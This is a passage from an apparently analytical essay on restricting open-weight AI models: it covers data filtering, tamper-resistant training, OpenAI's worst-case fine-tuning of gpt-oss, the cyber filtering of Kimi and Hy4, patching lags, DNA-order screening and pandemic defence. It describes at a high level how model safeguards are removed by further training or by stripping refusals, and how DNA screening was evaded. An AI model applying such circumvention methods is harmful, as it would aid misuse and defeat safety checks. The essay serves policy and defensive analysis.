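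Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere.

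### Training a model to resist alteration

The safeguards that failed after training on encyclopedia articles belong to a group of methods meant to suppress knowledge the model already has. In circuit breaking, the developer trains the model until its internal activity on dangerous text is scrambled, while keeping its activity on harmless text the same. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it.

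These methods work well until someone trains the model further. The knowledge then comes back easily, which suggests that it was hidden rather than removed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research that reversed similar methods with fewer than 100 training examples, and calls the available protections for open-weight models immature.

Circuit breaking complements filtering. It stopped the models from using dangerous passages they were given, which filtering could not do, while filtering held up better against retraining. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood both attacks at once. They also trained models on dangerous documents rewritten to teach false biology. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

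| Method | What stays in the published file | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | All the dangerous knowledge | Removes the refusals, or downloads a copy without them |
| Filtered training data | General skills, and whatever the filter missed | Supplies the missing material |
| Training to resist alteration | Most of the knowledge, in suppressed form | Trains the model further |

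Casper and colleagues conclude that further training can undo any safeguard, given enough training and data, so a developer can only hope to make this too much trouble for most attackers. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern filtering training data. Researchers don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters, or whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Filters also have to work in many languages, and a developer may not discover that one has failed until after an expensive training run.

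### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested how often the published version refuses dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker won't use the model as published. Machine tests of low-tar cigarettes had the same flaw, because they didn't account for how smokers would respond.

OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to publish it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and trained some copies to be as good as possible at hacking and others at biology. The biology copies could also search the web.

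In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The altered model answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model that could search the web.

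OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much the release added.

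This is a better basis for a release decision than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can do once the refusals are removed. But OpenAI judged its own model, and an attacker with better methods than OpenAI had in 2025 could draw more capability from the same weights. The conclusion that gpt-oss added little also depended on which models were already public, so the earlier objection that small additions accumulate applies here too.

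The tests also gave a discouraging result for filtering. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but it had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest.

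The two studies are compatible if the effect of filtering depends on how thorough it is. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that their word list flagged, whereas a model that loses only half of its biology texts can learn much the same facts from the other half. gpt-oss is also far larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which may explain some of the difference. Casper and colleagues note that developers rarely publish enough about their filters, such as how much they removed, to allow a proper comparison.

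### When removable safeguards are still worth having

Even a safeguard that experts can remove may stop people who don't know how, or don't care enough to look for an altered copy. But safeguards also get in the way of defenders, as Hugging Face's responders found when hosted models refused to help them. Commey gives a condition for when the safeguards do more good than harm. In simplified form, it is

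$$\delta m > f d$$

where $m$ is the yearly harm that opportunistic actors would do with an unrestricted model and $\delta$ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. On the other side, $d$ is the yearly harm that defenders would prevent with the unrestricted model, and $f$ is the share of that work the safeguards obstruct. Sophisticated actors don't appear because Commey assumes they can remove the safeguards, so they do the same damage either way. His full version also counts other benefits that the safeguards reduce, and any difference in irreversible harm.

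Suppose opportunistic actors would do $100 million of damage a year with an unrestricted model, and defenders would use it to prevent $300 million. Safeguards that deter 40% of the misuse and obstruct 10% of the defensive work would prevent $40 million of damage but allow $30 million that defenders would have stopped, a net gain of $10 million. If the safeguards obstructed 15% of the defensive work, they would allow $45 million, a net loss of $5 million. Commey's illustrative values are 62% for misuse deterred and 13% for work obstructed, but nobody has measured either for a real model.

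The balance can change once somebody publishes a copy without the safeguards, because both attackers and defenders can switch to it. If half of the deterred attackers and half of the obstructed defenders switch, the damage the safeguards prevent and the damage they allow both halve, and the net gain falls from $10 million to $5 million. But defenders may be slower to switch. A hospital's rules, for example, may forbid software from an unknown source. If three-quarters of the attackers switch and only a quarter of the defenders do, the safeguards prevent $10 million of damage and allow $22.5 million.

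The same condition applies to filtering, except that defenders can't get the missing knowledge by downloading an altered copy of the same model. In biology this may matter little, because few people need a general-purpose model to know how to make a virus more infectious, and a vaccine laboratory can give the model the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that host their models could do something similar by giving trusted users access to a library of sensitive material.

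Filtering could harm a model's useful abilities much more in cybersecurity, since repairing a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two.

### Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two Chinese companies tried to separate hacking ability from general programming skills in late 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in a collection of text used midway through training and in a set of practice tasks in which the model earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming skills.

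On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model still outperformed its predecessor.

A fall from 90.5% to 81.0% removes about a tenth of the successes. If attacks succeeded a tenth less often, attackers could make up for it with 12% more attempts. The effect could be larger on long attacks. If an attack had five steps and the two scores were the chances of completing each one, it would succeed 35% of the time instead of 61%. But even after the filtering, the new Kimi model is better at hacking than the previous one, so an attacker who already had the previous model still gains from the release, though less than if Moonshot had not filtered it.

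Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November and said it would publish the weights later. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Leaving out testing could hurt defenders, who often hire people to attack their systems and report what they find.

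No independent measurement of either effect seems to be public. Moonshot's figures come from its own test, and The Indian Express reported that nobody had verified them. Tencent relied on its own security specialists, who found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. Tencent promised to publish a report on its safety tests with the weights.

Outsiders can test how well a published model hacks, but to measure how much the filtering reduced that skill, they need the unfiltered version, which only the developer has. Moonshot and Tencent could give both versions to a body such as AISI, which could compare them to test whether further training restores the lost skill, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, and whether filtering has made the model worse at repairing software.

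### Attackers can choose another model

Even a safeguard that nobody can remove affects only attackers who use the model it is built into. Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one with minimal evaluation. Removing hacking skills from Hy4 would not stop a group like Vapor Panda, which ran ARTEX mostly on a DeepSeek model.

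Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time with an unfiltered version of a new model and 20% with a filtered one. If attackers had no alternative, filtering would halve the number of successful attacks. But if 80% of them use an older open model with a success rate of 36%, the average success rate is about 33%, and filtering reduces successful attacks by only 18%. If all of them use the older model, the reduction is 10%. And if another unfiltered model is as good as the new one would have been without filtering, filtering the new one achieves nothing against attackers who can easily switch.

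Filtering is therefore most valuable in a model that would otherwise be the best available to attackers. Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" fits this reasoning. Filtering a model that is already behind its open competitors mainly affects careless users and attackers who haven't compared the alternatives.

Pushing attackers to another model is less likely to backfire than pushing OxyContin users to heroin. An attacker would already have chosen the other model if it were more useful for doing damage, so removing one option rarely makes the attacker more dangerous. A safer model is most likely to increase total harm by weakening defenders. It could also encourage a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept private, because the developer overestimates how well a filter works.

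If several leading developers filtered their models at once, attackers would have fewer good substitutes. China's draft export rules could push Chinese companies toward filtering. The Indian Express reports that the rules would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. But attackers could keep the unfiltered models they already have, including the original Kimi K3. Those models would become less useful as defenders fixed the flaws the models can find, unless someone improved the models with further training or a tool like ARTEX.

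## Defences that work whoever holds the model

Filtering a new model does nothing about the unfiltered models that attackers already have. Other defences target an attacker's computers or materials, or protect the victims, so they work whichever model the attacker uses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach societal adaptation, which means reducing the damage expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper compares it to adapting to climate change, as opposed to cutting emissions.

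### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on models act on the first two events, and adaptation acts on the other three.

Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example by keeping a necessary material from attackers or by making punishment likely. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits further damage after the initial harm. In the formula for expected harm, avoidance mostly lowers the attempt rate $a$, defence the success rate $s$, and remedy the damage $d$.

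Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. The company can hide its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train employees to spot such emails or require a second person's approval to open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them (remedy).

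If three such measures each halved one factor, expected harm would fall to an eighth. The benefit is smaller when one event defeats two measures at once, such as when an intruder who gets past a hospital's defences also deletes its backups.

### A cyberattack that didn't happen

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, this one was a short program that got past two-factor authentication, and a criminal group planned to use it on many targets at once. Google found the flaw first and worked with the maker on a patch. The Next Web reports that Google stopped the attack, but Google says only that it may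 have.

Disrupting the group was a form of avoidance, and the patch was a form of defence. If the attack had gone ahead, the victims would have needed a remedy, such as clean backups and people who had practised restoring them. For attacks on infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the electricity grid, and compensation that spreads the cost. Recovery doesn't depend on knowing in advance which flaw the attacker will use.

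This attack involved a single flaw and a defender with an unusually large security team. AI models now find thousands of flaws, many in software that a few volunteers maintain.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Somebody has to check a reported flaw and write a patch, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install the patch. Either stage can fall behind.

The best public record of the first stage comes from Project Glasswing. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026) relays that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average and that several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

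By November the gap between findings and fixes looked much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the eight weeks before the latest update, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings (0.6%) as fixed, but that figure exaggerates the failure because most of the findings were unconfirmed. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had confirmed about 6,000 by hand, so maintainers hadn't yet received many of the rest. The ledger probably also misses some repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. Outsiders can't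 settle how many were repaired, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

To address the shortage of human checkers, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to maintainers who sign up. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A working exploit is especially useful because an engineer can use it to confirm the flaw at once.

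The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. They rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess, according to VulnCheck. Anthropic's testers had looked only at findings rated high or critical, which may explain part of the difference. The service moves the work of checking to maintainers, and Anthropic intends it for teams with time to spare.

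### How quickly organisations install patches

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches is the largest survey of the second stage. It covers flaws on the American government's list of those that attackers are already exploiting. According to CPO Magazine, the median time to patch these flaws rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations fully patched only 26% of them. The data end in October 2025, before Mythos existed.

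Security Point Break (2026), a security blog, relays that organisations fixed 63.7 million instances (each being one flaw on one system) in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances grew from 296 million to 527 million, so the share they fixed fell from roughly 17% to 12%.

The security-testing company Synack found the opposite trend among its customers. Their average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Companies that pay for continuous testing are probably better organised than most, so both results could be right. That would be a problem, because attackers can concentrate on the slowest companies.

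Estimates of how fast attackers move vary even more. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cites an average of under 20 hours from a flaw's discovery to a working exploit, but Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) warns that this figure may not be very relevant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* instead reports the median time from a flaw's publication to its known use in an attack, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An organisation that patches within 43 days would therefore have patched in time for more than half of these flaws. But attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day of publication, when few users could have installed a patch.

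So far, AI-discovered flaws don't seem unusually useful to attackers. Of 1,061 such flaws, attackers are known to have used 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who counted them, thinks frontier models are for now more likely to help defenders. His count leaves out any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret, so it can't measure how much AI is helping attackers find flaws.

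deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI eventually to make code harder to exploit than ever, with a dangerous period before that. Hardening could help during this period, because it makes a flaw less useful to an attacker even before anyone has patched it. Many of the flaws that Mythos found involve programs that misuse the computer's memory. TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead* recommends protections that block this kind of attack while the program runs. Its author is an executive at a company in that business, but the reasoning is sound for power stations and water plants, which often can't stop to install an update.

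### A biological attack

Suppose someone wants to use a model's instructions to make and release a known virus. They would still need laboratory skill and the virus's DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and these companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is avoidance, because it happens before the virus exists. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that export controls on chemical weapons already work similarly, mainly by restricting ingredients rather than information about how to use them.

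Most large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders voluntarily. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity, which would leave about a fifth with other sellers. An American framework from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. Neither the framework nor the guidance legally required every seller to screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025.

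Two tests show what screening can miss. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A buyer could also split an order between companies so that none of them would see the whole sequence. In the second test, published in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that their DNA no longer resembled anything in the databases. Existing screening software missed many of them, but after an update it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

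The second result is encouraging because the makers could fix the software without anyone's permission, and nobody had to withdraw an AI model. But the researchers tested the designs only on a computer, without making the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3% would be harmful. Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who already owns a machine that makes DNA. Replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, the security scholar Michael O'Hanlon suggests screening people who seek access to advanced synthesis tools. He also warns that biology is much harder to police than nuclear technology, because inspectors have no large, distinctive buildings to look for.

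If the attacker makes the virus, defence means keeping people from catching it. Filters, better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light can clean indoor air, and tight-fitting masks protect essential workers. These measures work against many airborne germs, including new ones. They do less against diseases that spread by touch or through food.

An outbreak has to be noticed before anyone can respond to it. If infections double every four days, finding the outbreak 12 days earlier means one-eighth as many people have caught the virus when the response begins. Health agencies already test sewage, and some test air travellers, but most of these tests detect only the germs they were designed to find, so they may miss a new one.

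A vaccine takes longer. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. An international coalition wants to cut this to 100 days, but even in that time, one infection would become more than 33 million if cases doubled every four days and nothing slowed the spread. Masks and cleaner air would have to hold back the virus until a vaccine was ready, so governments need to buy masks and air-cleaning equipment before an outbreak.

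### What exists and what is only a proposal

| Defence | Stage | State of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| AI searches for flaws in shared software | Defence | Running, with company funding; repairs lag far behind |
| Help for power and water operators | Defence | Anthropic announced a programme in October 2026; no results yet |
| AI-assisted testing for schools, small hospitals and local government | Defence | Mostly a proposal |
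| Backups and recovery drills | Remedy | Common, but uneven |
| Screening of DNA orders | Avoidance | Widespread but voluntary for many sellers; universal legal duties are mostly proposals |
| Screening buyers of DNA-making machines | Avoidance | Some guidance; mostly a proposal |
| Clean indoor air in most public buildings | Defence | A proposal, apart from hospitals and some other sites |
| Testing of sewage and travellers | Remedy | Running in some countries, mostly for known germs |
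| Vaccines within 100 days | Remedy | A funded goal that nobody has yet met for a new virus |

Companies lose money when criminals break into their systems, so AI developers can sell them cyber defences. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing within two months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). But nobody earns much from preventing an epidemic, so pandemic defence depends on governments, whose interest tends to fade. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, though mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design.

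### The case for resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in defences like these before they resort to extraordinary controls on AI. They call a control extraordinary if it acts on predicted harms, burdens companies that haven't caused the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features a control has, the stronger its justification needs to be.

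Like Toner, they expect access denial to become more burdensome and less effective. Because open models are only months behind, a government that wanted to keep a capability from spreading would have to license models, then restrict open weights, and perhaps eventually control what researchers publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make all these controls ineffective, whereas resilience doesn't depend on one barrier.

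Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them for free, including attackers. But defenders know their own systems better and paid for much of the tools' development, so fuzzers became mainly a defensive tool. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites.

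The precedent is weaker for biology, because society could put up with broken websites while it learned but couldn't learn from engineered pandemics in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack depends on many steps after the instructions, such as buying materials and using specialised equipment, and that governments can act on those steps now. Governments can do this but mostly haven't. The essay explains that resilience needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order.

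They do accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limiting access might help in the short run. The dispute is mostly about what to do if the defences are not ready in time.

### Expected deaths while defences are missing

One rough estimate from the debate over open-weight models is that there would be about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average if developers published models that can substantially help amateurs make biological weapons and defences had not greatly improved. Most years would have no additional deaths, because nearly all of the total comes from a small chance of a pandemic.

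Covid killed around 30 million people. If the models raised the chance of a similar pandemic by 0.1 percentage points a year, they would cause an expected 30,000 deaths a year. The toll would reach 100,000 if the increase were about 0.33 points, or somewhat less if some of the pandemics were worse than Covid. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for this, open weights would have to raise the world's economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same models as a hosted service.

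The comparison is based on the assumptions that safeguards on hosted models would stop most of this misuse and that the models would help amateurs. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not detect such help with models from mid-2025. The least certain input is the number of people who would try and have at least some competence. Sceptics note that terrorists could already kill many people by cheap and simple means, and hardly ever choose the most destructive plan available. Others reply that a few attempts would be enough, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire more, as mass shootings do. Some people think that even 0.1 points is too low.

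Some people who accept the estimate still support publication because they worry more about humans losing control of far more capable AI systems, and open weights let outside researchers study how to prevent that. If such a disaster would kill all eight billion people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average, eight times the estimated yearly death toll. But this result depends heavily on the size of the reduction in probability, which nobody can measure. Critics add that safety researchers have mostly used small open models and rarely the largest ones. Developers could publish the small models, with the virology filtered out, and give researchers special access to the rest. Even supporters of publication expect to change their minds once models can help design new weapons or greatly speed up AI research itself.

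By the same estimate, if good biological defences will be ready on a certain date, each month that a dangerous model stays unpublished before then saves about 8,000 lives on average. Having the defences ready a month sooner saves about as many. A four-month delay would save about 33,000 lives. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that restrictions may gain only a few months, but even a few months are worth having if somebody uses them to build the defences.

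The same figures are a rough guide to how much to spend. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would save an average of 10,000 lives a year, worth $10 billion to $100 billion annually. If the true risk were a hundredth of the estimate, the programme would still be worth $100 million to $1 billion a year. It would also help against natural epidemics.

### Damage that nobody can repair

Some harm can't be undone, however much money is spent on recovery. A hospital can restore its files after an outage, but it can't bring back a patient who died while the systems were down. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some harm may be permanent even if it goes unchecked only briefly. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A pandemic could also stop factories from making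 vaccines if too many of their workers are ill or afraid to come in.

For damage on that scale, most of the protection has to come from avoidance and defence. At present there is some time for avoidance to work, because making a virus takes weeks and involves purchases that a supplier can notice. If a future method needed only ordinary supplies and a few hours, screening purchases would not detect it, and governments' only remaining options would be the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes or restrictions on the models.

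Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on an AI capability are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to restrict it. Ordinary hacking tools often don't meet these conditions, because patches and backups limit the damage and defenders need much the same tools. A model that could guide a novice through causing a pandemic would meet the first two conditions today, but targeted restriction would be possible only until somebody published its weights.
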